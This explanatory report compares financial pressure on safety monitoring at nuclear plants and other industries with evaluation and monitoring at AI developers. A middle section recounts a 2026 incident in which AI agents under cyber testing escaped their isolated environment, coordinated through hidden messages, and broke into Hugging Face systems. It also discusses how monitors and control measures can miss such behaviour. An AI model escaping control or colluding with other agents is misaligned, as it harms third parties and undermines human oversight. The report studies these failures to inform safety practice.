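There is a good argument that safety rules kept safer equipment out of American reactors. When the NRC approved Oconee's digital protection system, all-digital systems were already running in France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and several other countries. These systems check themselves continuously and can reveal some faults that would go unnoticed in an analogue system until the next test. The NRC has since relaxed its approach. In 2018, after more than 50 public meetings, it endorsed industry guidance on making some digital changes to safety-related systems. According to *NRC Moves to Boost Nuclear Plant Digital Upgrades*, published by the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, owners could use a "qualitative assessment" to show that a change would not make malfunctions more likely.

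Other regulators shared the NRC's concern about software, however. In late 2009, French, British and Finnish regulators questioned whether the parts of Areva's system were independent of one another. The problems at Oconee show that even a two-year review could miss something important. The old systems also still worked well, so there was less urgency to accept a new kind of risk. The NRC was right to demand protection against a shared software fault, but changing the guidance in the middle of a review is harder to defend, because it made the cost and duration of an upgrade difficult to predict.

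The rules explain only part of the delay. The successful review took two of Oconee's ten years, and few owners followed even after the NRC had approved the system there. Each had a financial reason to let another plant go first. At Comanche Peak, the researchers estimated the cost at $250 million for the first plant but as little as $150 million for a later one that could reuse the first plant's work. The government's $50 million for Limerick offset some of the extra cost of going first, and the researchers expected the owner to share its engineering documents with other plants. Later applicants will still need specialist reviewers at the NRC, which has lost a sixth of its staff since 2024.

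## Evaluation and monitoring at AI developers

A reactor's monitoring instruments are hardware that an owner buys once and may keep for decades. At a company that develops advanced AI models, the equivalent is mostly software and staff time, and the cost recurs with every new model. Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before or during its use. Monitoring means watching for harmful actions by a model during training, testing or use. Some of the most detailed evidence on how a developer has paid for this work concerns OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, but it does not show how other companies divide their money.

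### What the checks cost

Computing power is the most direct cost. To evaluate a model, a developer has to run it on many tasks, often at full effort. ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, has 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In July 2026, some of the company's models worked on their tasks for days. Monitoring also needs computing power. In one method, software reads a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts, and raises an alarm if the reasoning points to something harmful.

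An AI developer can move processors directly from monitoring to training its next model or serving paying customers, whereas the money TEPCO saved on intruder detectors could not make a reactor produce more electricity.

Developers also need specialists to build the tests. A test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may need its own dataset, outside experts and fine-tuning, which is further training to bring out abilities that a determined user might reach. Other staff have to investigate alarms. If a monitor reads a million runs a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, it raises 1,000 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, checking them takes about 167 hours, which is a day's work for 21 people on eight-hour shifts. The developer can make the monitor less sensitive, but then it misses more real problems. For a similar reason, Küsters warns in *The OpenAI-Hugging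 Face Incident* that spotting a problem in one run is not the same as having an alarm that works across millions.

Evaluating a model before release also takes time. During each extra week, the developer earns nothing from the model, and a competitor may release a better one.

It is hard to say what share of a developer's spending goes to evaluation and monitoring. Reporters have quoted two percentages for OpenAI, a promised 20 percent and a reported 1 to 2 percent, but both refer to computing power for research into controlling future systems, not to testing or monitoring current ones. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was investing "significantly more" computing power in monitoring, but it gave neither an amount nor a starting level. An outsider cannot calculate a figure from these statements that is comparable with WIPP's maintenance budget or TEPCO's lease fees.

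*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and 9 percent of small firms, actively monitored the AI systems they had in operation. The survey covered organisations that use AI, not the companies that develop the most advanced models, and it did not measure spending, so it does not show how much those developers spend on monitoring.

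### A pledge of computing power, 2023–2024

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. It expected many of its teams to contribute, so some of that computing power may have been meant for teams other than the new one.

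The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fixed amount of computing power at a growing company. If OpenAI had spread it evenly, at 5 percent of its July 2023 computing power each year, while its total computing power doubled every year, the share of the total would have fallen from 5 percent in the first year to about 0.6 percent in the fourth.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They said that the team never received anything close to the promised amount. According to them, its allocation in the company's quarterly budget was far smaller, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra processors between budget rounds. They said that vice-president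 Bob McGrew passed on the refusals and that others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

One source said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent at first and most of it in the fourth year. Under the last reading, the team could have had very little computing power in its first year and still been on schedule, but OpenAI closed the team long before the fourth year.

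A later investigation by the New Yorker put the team's share at about 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew. The summary does not say whether this is a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023 or of what it had later, and the difference could be large.

These accounts come close to settling whether the cause was financial, since people asked for resources and named managers refused. But they rest on anonymous sources, some of whom feared for their jobs or their shares in the company, and they do not record the managers' reasons. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, gave a reason when he resigned, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources backed him and said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when the board dismissed and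 then reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman. The team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had voted for the dismissal and took no further part in the team's work, which left it without anyone influential enough to argue for its share of compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

The team did long-term research, so its shortage of resources was not a failure of monitoring equipment. In their reply to Leike, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, emphasised rigorous testing of models under development. Some of the resources the team did not get may therefore have gone to evaluation, though no published figure confirms this. Fortune (2024) named eight more people who left after Leike and Sutskever, including the cofounder John Schulman. OpenAI lost their experience, but the list does not show how many people did safety work afterwards.

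### Shorter testing, 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers of OpenAI's new model o3 had only days for safety tests, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved said that they lacked resources and that the tests had become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes the tester who used the word "reckless" and thought that this was a time for more caution, not less. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) also covered the story, but all three outlets relied on the Financial Times, so they count as one report.

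The sources said that OpenAI shortened the tests because it wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. This is direct testimony, but the sources were anonymous and unhappy with the change.

Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI believed that automation had made testing more efficient. That is a fair answer to the comparison of months with days, because automated tests can cover a great deal in one night. But it does not address the same report's finding that OpenAI had committed to tests for misuse that involved fine-tuning, but had carried them out only on older, less capable models. The company answered that no standard required fine-tuning and that it followed best practice and documented what it did.

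Omitting fine-tuning matters more than the number of days. A model that fails to help with a dangerous task in an ordinary test may still be able to do so, and fine-tuning is one way to find out. An evaluation without fine-tuning can miss this ability, much as a reactor's channel test can miss a bad sensor.

Testers also evaluated "checkpoints", versions of a model that OpenAI was still developing. A former employee called this bad practice, but OpenAI said the checkpoints were almost identical to the released models. Whether testing a checkpoint is good enough depends on what the company changed afterwards.

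Two months later, OpenAI said it was increasing its safety tests because it expected some of o3's successors to reach the high-risk level for biological weapons, as Fortune (2025) reported. The announcement suggests that the company did not treat testing simply as a cost to cut, but Fortune did not report the size of the increase.

### Test runs without the usual safeguards, 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software when working as agents, which can run code and use other software tools. Some of the models escaped their isolated test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* show that staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier.

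| Date in 2026 | What staff or security tools noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent leave messages for other agents and saw forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know what this meant |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to a test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
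| 5 July | An alert after agents had overloaded a shared software service | Staff took the service offline and repaired it; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of passwords and keys | Staff began stopping the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

The tests ran without several safeguards that OpenAI uses in its public products, including the filters that block dangerous cyber requests and the automatic review of the models' actions. OpenAI's stated reason for deliberately removing safeguards was accurate measurement, not cost. It says that a model stopped by a filter does not show what it can do.

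That reason is convincing for safeguards that block actions but weaker for monitoring, because software that only reads a model's reasoning and alerts a person does not affect the test result until someone intervenes. OpenAI later estimated that the monitor it now runs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The test's purpose does not seem to have ruled out such a monitor. OpenAI may have left it out to save computing power, because it trusted the isolated environment, or because nobody thought of it, so a financial motive is only an inference.

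The estimate also deserves some caution. Before re-examining old transcripts, OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to recognise the behaviour seen in this incident, so the monitor will naturally do well on the same incident. Technicians at WIPP got a similarly misleadingly good result when they cleaned a detector just before testing it.

Better monitoring might not have been enough. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool raised the alarm and responders correctly traced the activity to agents in a test, but the on-call staff let the test continue. Responders acted more forcefully on 5 July, but they dealt with the damaged service rather than the agents' habit of working together. Within three days of the outage alert, the agents had found another way to exchange messages. Technicians at Davis-Besse had similarly treated a symptom rather than its cause each time they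 replaced a clogged filter.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that OpenAI "knew in late May". According to OpenAI's narrower account, one team had seen the activity, but its significance was not apparent to the people in charge of the July response. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some early signs could have led to earlier action.

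Time pressure is as hard to prove as budget pressure. The tests resumed two days after a serious compromise, which looks quick, but OpenAI does not mention a deadline. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that the company never planned to release, so it had no launch date.

### What OpenAI spent afterwards

OpenAI responded by locking away the prototype and delaying its most advanced training runs, which also delays any resulting products. It committed more computing power to monitoring. According to Fortune (2026), the company now looks more closely at the agents' reasoning, tool use and actions. It also plans automated alerts that reach safety, security and research staff within 30 minutes of a severe incident.

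OpenAI gave outsiders more access than it had first planned. In updates to its July notice, OpenAI (2026) said that the security company CrowdStrike was checking its findings and that two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, were assessing the models' behaviour. METR (2026) reports that the first visit to OpenAI's premises was planned to last two days. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice in August, and for the last visit it supplied a fuller set of transcripts because METR had pointed out that the data it had received were incomplete.

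OpenAI delayed its main training runs, so it was probably not thinking only of speed. But it took all these steps after a public break-in, when doing nothing would also have been expensive. It responded quickly, as TEPCO did with its repairs in 2021, so it could probably have afforded the work earlier.

### A model of a race

The testers of o3 blamed competition for the shorter tests. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed how competition can have this effect even when every developer fears an accident.

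Their model has *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution *s*, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise, a disaster leaves everyone with nothing.

A team values its own safe win at 1 and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

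Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, not even their own, and that all teams choose the same *s*. One team considers cutting its precautions by a small amount *d*. Its chance of winning rises from 1/*n* by *d*/μ, and each win gained this way is worth *es* on average, the extra value of a safe win by its own side. Against this, in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway, its AI is now less safe by *d*. The cut pays as long as *es*/μ is greater than 1/*n*, so the teams keep cutting until:

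**s = μ / (n × e)**

If the result is above 1, all teams take full precautions. More rivals and more enmity reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because skill then decides the race and a team gains less by skipping precautions.

Now suppose that everyone can see everyone's capability, and the leading team is ahead by Δ. The second team can win only by choosing a level of precaution below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's level. It prefers to do so if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, the value to it of letting the leader win. To stay ahead, the leader therefore cannot go above:

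**s = Δ / e**

A leader can be careful only when its nearest rival is far behind. The table gives the average risk of disaster calculated from the two formulas.

| Risk of disaster | Two teams, capabilities unknown | Two teams, all known | Five teams, capabilities unknown | Five teams, all known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% | 83% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 42% | 60% | 67% |
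| μ = 4, e = 1 | 0% | 23% | 20% | 45% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that, in every row of the table, the race is more dangerous when the teams know more. Teams that know nothing each plan for an average race, but when they know everything, the leader cuts its precautions in the many races that are close.

The o3 reports fit this mechanism, since pre-release testing is a precaution that takes time and OpenAI's named competitors were close behind it. But the model covers only a single race with a single winner, whereas AI developers release one system after another and can learn from an accident that is not final. It also assumes that carelessness has no consequences for a developer short of disaster. The Hugging Face break-in delayed OpenAI's training runs and led to a long investigation, which gives even a selfish company some reason to pay for monitoring.

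In a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues, which combines an arms race with a patent race, investing in safety can increase risk because developers respond by deploying immature systems sooner. Such models can illustrate how competition might affect precautions, but not measure how strong the pressure is at a real company.

### Drift or learning

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are already sliding towards failure in the way Diane Vaughan described. It examines four conditions and argues that all are present: production pressure, false confidence from past success, safety information that does not reach decision-makers, and weak independent oversight.

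Their case for production pressure is weaker than it looks. They write that the competition between AI developers has few precedents outside wartime, and cite the race model, a history of the atomic bomb and a book on nuclear weapons accidents, none of which is a study of an AI company. They also cite the Hugging Face incident in their discussion of false confidence. It shows that controls failed, but not that earlier releases without accidents had made anyone complacent.

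Their point about information fits the incident much better, given what one team saw in May and what the leaders did not know in July. The advice of 27 June was one decision by on-call staff. It may resemble the pattern they describe at NASA, where the people who wanted to stop had to prove their case, but that pattern takes many uneventful repetitions to develop.

Barkett and colleagues chose the Challenger explosion, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes because investigators had documented them well, and they note that such cases cannot show how often the same conditions end in failure. They also concede that "consistency is not proof". Researchers leaving a company, or a company rewriting its safety policy, could mean either that standards are slipping or that the organisation is learning.

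One proposed way to tell whether a company is learning or letting its standards slip is to look at what prompts its policy changes. New information about safety should prompt them if the company is learning, and competitors' moves should prompt them if its standards are slipping. The evidence from OpenAI is mixed. According to the Financial Times' sources, the company shortened its tests to keep up with rivals, but it expanded monitoring in 2026 because of what an incident had revealed. Two changes are far too few to draw a conclusion from, and improvements after a public accident are the easiest kind to find.

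### Where the comparison with nuclear plants holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Much of this literature is about weapons, rivalry between states and international control, while studies of domestic safety regulation are fairly recent. Hatz concludes that the analogy is useful even though the technologies differ, because it provides concepts and warnings and makes people more willing to consider ambitious policies.

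This defence works for someone looking for ideas, but not for someone asking whether cost pressure leads AI developers to neglect monitoring, as it did at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. The nuclear cases are evidence for that causal link only if the conditions that mattered there also exist at AI developers. Hatz's selection of works may also favour the analogy. She left out works that discussed it without studying a nuclear case closely enough or without making recommendations, which probably excluded some critics.

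Some common objections to the analogy are weaker when AI is compared with a power station. Hatz contrasts the leading role of private companies in AI with the early state control of nuclear technology, but a for-profit electricity company ran Davis-Besse, and its managers had schedules and costs in mind. Another common objection is that software is hard to verify. In the literature Hatz reviewed, this is mostly a problem for states checking whether others are keeping to an agreement. A developer can read its own models' transcripts.

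A more serious difference is that AI developers have no agreed way to measure whether a monitor works. A technician can hold a radioactive source of known strength up to an air monitor and check that the monitor responds correctly. A developer can test its AI monitor on examples of bad behaviour, but this shows only whether the monitor detects those examples. The next model may misbehave in a way that nobody thought to include. The standard test for a gas detector has a similar gap, because it does not detect a blocked port.

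The unavailability formula is also not useful for AI monitors, because they do not fail at a steady average rate. A monitor may work well until the developer trains a more capable model, then suddenly miss most of what matters. Copies of the same monitor in a thousand test runs would all miss the same things, just as a fault in the software shared by the four channels at Oconee could affect all of them.

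For the same reason, an AI monitor has no fixed working life. Investigators could judge the detectors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa partly by their age, but an AI monitor can be out of date after a few months. Without a due date for replacement, deferred maintenance is much harder to prove, unless the developer has set its own rule, such as revising the monitor before training each new model.

Rapid change also has an advantage, because a developer can install a better monitor in far less time than the ten years Duke Energy needed at Oconee, and can keep selling its product in the meantime. High replacement costs explain much of why reactors keep old instruments, but they are a poor excuse for an AI company. Developers are more tempted to cut running costs, since they can free up processors on any day by monitoring fewer runs.

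In both fields, the benefit of monitoring is invisible. A test run without a monitor looks the same as one in which a good monitor found nothing wrong. A manager who moves processors from monitoring to training can show a better model a few months later, while a colleague who kept the monitor running may have no visible result to report.

AI developers can make some of that benefit visible by keeping their transcripts, running a better monitor over them later and counting what the old one missed. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026 and found that unauthorised messages between agents had become more frequent during a training run that ended before the July break-in.

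## Statistical evidence on financial pressure and safety

Investigators went to WIPP, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and Davis-Besse because something had already gone wrong there, so these cases are weak evidence on how often tight budgets harm safety. If 60 percent of the plants in an industry cut their maintenance budgets and the cuts had no effect on accidents, investigators of ten accidents would still find cuts at about six of the plants. If the cuts doubled the risk of an accident, they would find cuts at seven or eight. That difference is too small to detect from ten accident reports, and measuring the effect would also require counting the cuts at plants that had no accident.

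*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) mentions the explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005. The US Chemical Safety Board blamed it partly on a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. Other refineries may well have put off replacing a valve for the same reason and never exploded, so no accident investigator examined their decisions.

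A firm in financial trouble also changes in several ways at once. It may cut maintenance while its best engineers are leaving, and either could cause an accident. TEPCO's figures for its three nuclear sites avoid part of this problem because the sites shared a head office, but three sites are too few to rule out chance. Economists have therefore compared many firms, most of which had no disaster, and followed the same firms through good and bad years.

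### When money runs short

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She counted as an accident any event that killed or seriously injured someone or substantially damaged an aircraft. She then estimated how an airline's accident rate depended on its operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin matters because an accident is expensive and would itself reduce profits in the year it happened. In simplified form, her model is:

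**expected accidents = departures × e^(b × margin + other factors)**

The other factors include flight length, the airline's experience and the year. Her main estimate of b was −0.969. If the margin rises by 7.6 percentage points, which is one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the airlines differed), the accident rate is multiplied by e^(−0.969 × 0.076), or about 0.93. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, it falls from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

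This estimate is imprecise and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Good management could also explain it, since a capable manager may produce both profits and safe flights. Rose tested this by comparing each airline only with its own long-run average, and the estimate became larger and more precise. Lasting differences between managers are therefore an unlikely explanation, although an airline whose management got worse could still become both less profitable and less safe.

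Rose found the link between financial pressure and accidents was clearest at small airlines, with no clear effect at the six largest. She suggested that big airlines may raise money more easily, or that federal inspectors may enforce the rules on them more strictly. If inspection is the reason, the effect should also be weaker at closely inspected nuclear plants.

Cohn and Wardlaw matched government injury records from 25,380 workplaces to the accounts of the 2,251 listed US firms that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. When a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation (about 22 percent of its assets), injuries at its workplaces were 5.6 percent higher the next year. At the sample's average rate, that means roughly 4.4 injuries per 100 employees instead of 4.1. In industries with a lot of physical equipment, the increase was 7.7 percent. The estimates come from comparing each workplace with itself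 in other years. Future debt had no relation to current injuries, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt.

A firm's cash holdings did not predict injuries in the same comparison. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked for events that changed some firms' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety, and compared the affected workplaces with similar ones elsewhere.

| Event | Workplaces affected | Change in injuries for one standard deviation of cash flow | Main weakness |
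|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary US tax cut on foreign profits, 2004 | Those of firms with foreign profits | 8.7% fewer with more cash | Result is less certain when workplaces are matched within an industry |
| Credit crisis, 2007–2008 | Those of firms with much debt falling due | 11.9% more with less cash | Injury trends already differed before the crisis |
| Oil price swings, 2002–2009 | Non-oil workplaces of oil producers | 8.4% fewer with more cash | Only 19 affected firms |

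Each of the three tests is open to objection, but they involved largely different sets of firms and their results point the same way. The researchers concluded that a shortage of finance was the most likely explanation, though they did not consider the result on debt alone strong evidence of cause and effect. They also report an earlier study by Filer and Golbe, which found that firms with more debt had fewer safety violations. That study's sample was small, and a firm can cut safety spending in ways that injure people without breaking a rule.

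*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023), a working paper, examines firms that have broken a condition of a loan, which gives their lenders more say in how they are run. Workplace safety got worse afterwards, which the paper attributes to pressure from lenders to cut costs. Earlier research had mostly emphasised the benefits of lenders monitoring firms.

Cohn and Wardlaw left regulated utilities out of their sample, so it contains few if any owners of nuclear plants. Their results are better evidence about factories and warehouses than about reactors.

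### When managers have a target to hit

Managers can feel financial pressure even when their firm is not short of money. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) studied listed firms whose profits exactly met or slightly beat stock market analysts' forecasts. Earlier research had found that such firms are more likely than others to have adjusted their spending or accounts to meet the forecast.

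UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* describes data covering 868 firms and more than 35,000 yearly workplace records from 2002 to 2011. The median workplace had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees at firms that met the earnings forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share, compared with 3.69 at firms that missed it or beat it by more. The researchers' own summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), puts the gap at about 12 percent after adjusting for other differences.

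There were signs of two causes. Injuries rose with output per employee, which suggests faster work or longer hours, and they rose when discretionary spending fell. That spending includes training and supervision but also many things unrelated to safety, so it is only a rough measure of safety spending. The effect was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries raise a firm's insurance costs more, and at firms that depend on government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. This pattern supports the explanation, because the effect is weaker where others make injuries harder for managers to ignore.

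The main weakness is that Caskey and Ozel inferred the pressure from the result. A firm may land two cents above its forecast by luck, and nobody observed its managers deciding to save on safety. They also left out regulated companies. But later researchers have found similar patterns with other measures of pressure and other kinds of harm. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Qian and colleagues (2023) found injury rates 10 percent higher at firms targeted by short sellers, who bet that a share price will fall. Thomas and colleagues (2022) found that firms released about 15 percent more toxic material when they just met or beat their forecasts.

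Airline data show something similar. Madsen studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found them safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to a summary by BYU, where he did the work. An accident was 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent by which an airline's results departed from its profit goal. The finding for airlines doing very badly seems to conflict with Rose's. However, her model has a single coefficient for profit, so it can detect only a steady rise or fall in accidents as profit changes, not a peak near the goal.

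When a private equity firm buys all the shares of a listed company, the company no longer has to meet quarterly forecasts. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found a large and lasting fall in injury rates and fewer safety violations after these buyouts, although many people expect the new owner to cut safety spending. The University of Georgia's *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces* puts the fall in injury rates at 11 to 15 percent.

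An earlier draft, *Private equity buyouts and workplace safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2018), reported no such fall in injury rates when the company was already private before the buyout. That fits the idea that relief from stock market pressure made the difference. Firms cut fewer jobs in dangerous workplaces than in safe ones, so they do not seem to have lowered the injury rate just by closing or outsourcing dangerous work.

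The result is hard to reconcile with a simple theory that debt makes firms unsafe, because buyouts usually increase a company's debt. Two of the researchers had also linked debt to injuries in earlier work. The new owner's plans may explain the difference. Private equity firms intend to sell the company within a few years, and buyers will look at its injury record. In the 2020 paper, companies with larger falls in injuries were more likely to return to the stock market. A buyer can check an injury record much faster than they can find out whether the gas detectors work.

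### When stopping becomes expensive

High prices bring in money for maintenance, but they also make every lost hour of production more expensive. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) separated the two effects in US metal mines, using swings in world prices that no single mine could influence. Injuries and breaches of safety rules increased substantially when the price of a mine's product rose, but injuries fell when a price change only gave the mine more cash. The pressure to produce therefore outweighed the benefit of extra cash, which may help explain why North Sea maintenance backlogs grew while oil prices were high.

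In the nuclear industry, by contrast, the value of output seems to have encouraged safety. About half of American power reactors passed from regulated utilities to independent companies after states opened their electricity markets to competition. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at reactors that were sold with the change over the same years at those that were not, which removes any trend common to both groups. She found that safety improved after the sales and that the reactors also produced more electricity.

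Hausman's measures included fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and "initiating events", which are disturbances that could lead to an accident if the safety systems then failed. Because such events are rare, the estimates are noisy. In *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, written for general readers, Hausman (2014) concludes more cautiously that safety did not get worse and may have improved.

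Her explanation is that an owner selling into a competitive market gains by avoiding safety incidents. A regulated utility can usually recover its costs through customers' prices, so it loses less when a reactor is idle, but an independent owner earns from the reactor only while it runs. For example, a ten-day winter outage would cost Comanche Peak about $8.7 million. A $1 million repair that made such an outage 20 percentage points less likely would therefore avoid about $1.7 million in losses on average. The abstract of an earlier talk, Bay Area Science's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, mentions a formal model of these maintenance decisions and the hope that companies would work hard to avoid costly shutdowns.

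The profit motive may not explain all of the improvement at the reactors that were sold. The sales also put many reactors under companies that ran several, and experience at one plant can help at another. Buyers may have preferred plants that were easy to improve, in which case the unsold reactors are a poor guide to what would have happened without a sale.

Even if Hausman's explanation is right, it applies only to equipment whose failure stops the reactor, and a new air monitor does not prevent outages. The incentive to avoid outages can even discourage monitoring when looking for a fault means stopping the reactor, as FirstEnergy's resistance to an early inspection at Davis-Besse showed.

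### When someone else pays for the damage

A small company can sometimes escape the cost of an accident by going bankrupt, which weakens its reason to prevent one. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) tested this on Texas oil and gas producers. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, a 2001 law made them buy private insurance against damage that exceeded their own assets. Insurers set the premium partly by the company's safety history, so a careless driller had to pay for its risks in advance.

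Small producers' environmental records improved substantially and their output fell. Larger firms with better records took over most of the lost production. A lack of money alone does not easily explain the earlier damage, because the damage fell even though the law raised small producers' expenses. However, the improvement came partly from a change in which companies were drilling, so it does not show that each company became more careful.

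UC San Diego's *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation* explains that the damage is mostly pollution, such as contaminated groundwater, and that many of the firms run only one or a few wells. Boomhower therefore gives good evidence that liability affects small operators. A company with billions in assets has far more to lose and might respond much less to such a law.

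### Injuries, incidents and rare disasters

These studies count fairly common events because disasters are too rare to analyse in the same way. Suppose financial pressure doubles the risk of a reactor disaster, from one in 10,000 years of operation to one in 5,000. A hundred reactors running for 30 years would have a 74 percent chance of no disasters at the lower risk and a 55 percent chance at the higher, so a clean record would be weak evidence of which risk is the true one. Rose found that even fatal airline accidents, at about one per airline every six years, were too infrequent for precise estimates.

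Injury rates are a doubtful measure of investment in safety monitoring equipment. The leading causes of workplace injury in the United States are contact with objects, falls and overexertion, none of which a radiation monitor prevents. A plant could have very few falls even if many of its gas detectors did not work.

Injury data suggest that managers let safety slip when money is tight, even though injuries are visible and expensive. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury costs the firm roughly $99,000, but they advise readers to treat the figure with caution. A hidden failure in a monitor costs the firm nothing until there is an accident, so managers under financial pressure might neglect it more readily. This is an inference from how managers behave, and regulators may prevent such neglect at plants where they check the monitors.

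Incident counts are a closer measure of danger at a high-hazard organisation, but they depend on people noticing and reporting what happened. Rose found very few incidents on international flights in her data for 1981 to 1986, only 1 to 5 percent of the number she would have expected on domestic flights, and she suspected that airlines had not reported them. Among large airlines, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents, which could mean more danger or more honest reporting. Counts also depend heavily on how an incident is defined. According to *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, French nuclear operators report about 12,000 events a year, of which 600 to 800 are classed as significant for safety, and almost none of these reach the international database.

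The problem is worse for monitoring equipment because the equipment produces some of the data. A plant that neglects its gas detectors may report fewer leaks than one that maintains them, so a researcher comparing the two plants' incident reports could conclude that neglect was harmless.

Unplanned shutdowns are easy to count because a reactor owner can hardly hide one. They are a fair measure of how well the owner maintains pumps, valves and controls. But a shutdown may also mean that an instrument detected a real danger, as intended. The count includes false alarms and omits hidden failures, such as the cavity at Davis-Besse, which grew for years without shutting the reactor down.

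None of these studies measured the condition of monitoring equipment or what firms spent on it. Cohn and Wardlaw note that companies do not generally track their spending on safety. A direct test would compare owners' finances with maintenance records from many sites over the same months. The records would need to show when technicians tested each instrument, when it failed and how long the repair took. Such records exist, but those in the SINTEF study of shared failures came from only six installations, too few for a reliable comparison between rich and poor owners.

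## Why organisations put off spending on monitoring

The statistical studies link financial pressure to injuries and accidents, but they do not show how that pressure leads someone to leave a gas detector untested. Economists and safety researchers have proposed several explanations. In the economic ones, people compare costs with rewards and conclude that they gain from neglect. In most of the others, neglect builds up through small choices or comes to look normal, without anyone deciding on it. The explanations differ on who would have known about a fault and what they would have done about it, so they can be tested against the cases.

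### What a monitor is worth, and to whom

Suppose a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would do £1 billion of damage, and a monitor costing £200,000 a year would give people time to limit the damage to £200 million. In this invented example, the monitor would save an average of £800,000 a year (a thousandth of £800 million), which is four times its cost.

Monitoring is worth less to an owner who could not pay for all the damage an accident might cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that a firm with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because it loses everything either way. The paper also gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could cause losses in the billions. The company may build a plant that is not worth the risk, and then spend too little on running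 it safely.

If the owner in the example can pay at most £100 million, it loses £100 million in an accident with or without the monitor, so the monitor is worth nothing to the owner. The table shows the monitor's value to richer owners. The last column is for a different device, which prevents four accidents in five but does not limit the damage when one happens.

| Most the owner can pay | Yearly value of the monitor to the owner | Yearly value of the preventive device to the owner |
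|---|---|---|
| £100 million | nothing | £0.08 million |
| £300 million | £0.10 million | £0.24 million |
| £400 million | £0.20 million | £0.32 million |
| £1 billion | £0.80 million | £0.80 million |

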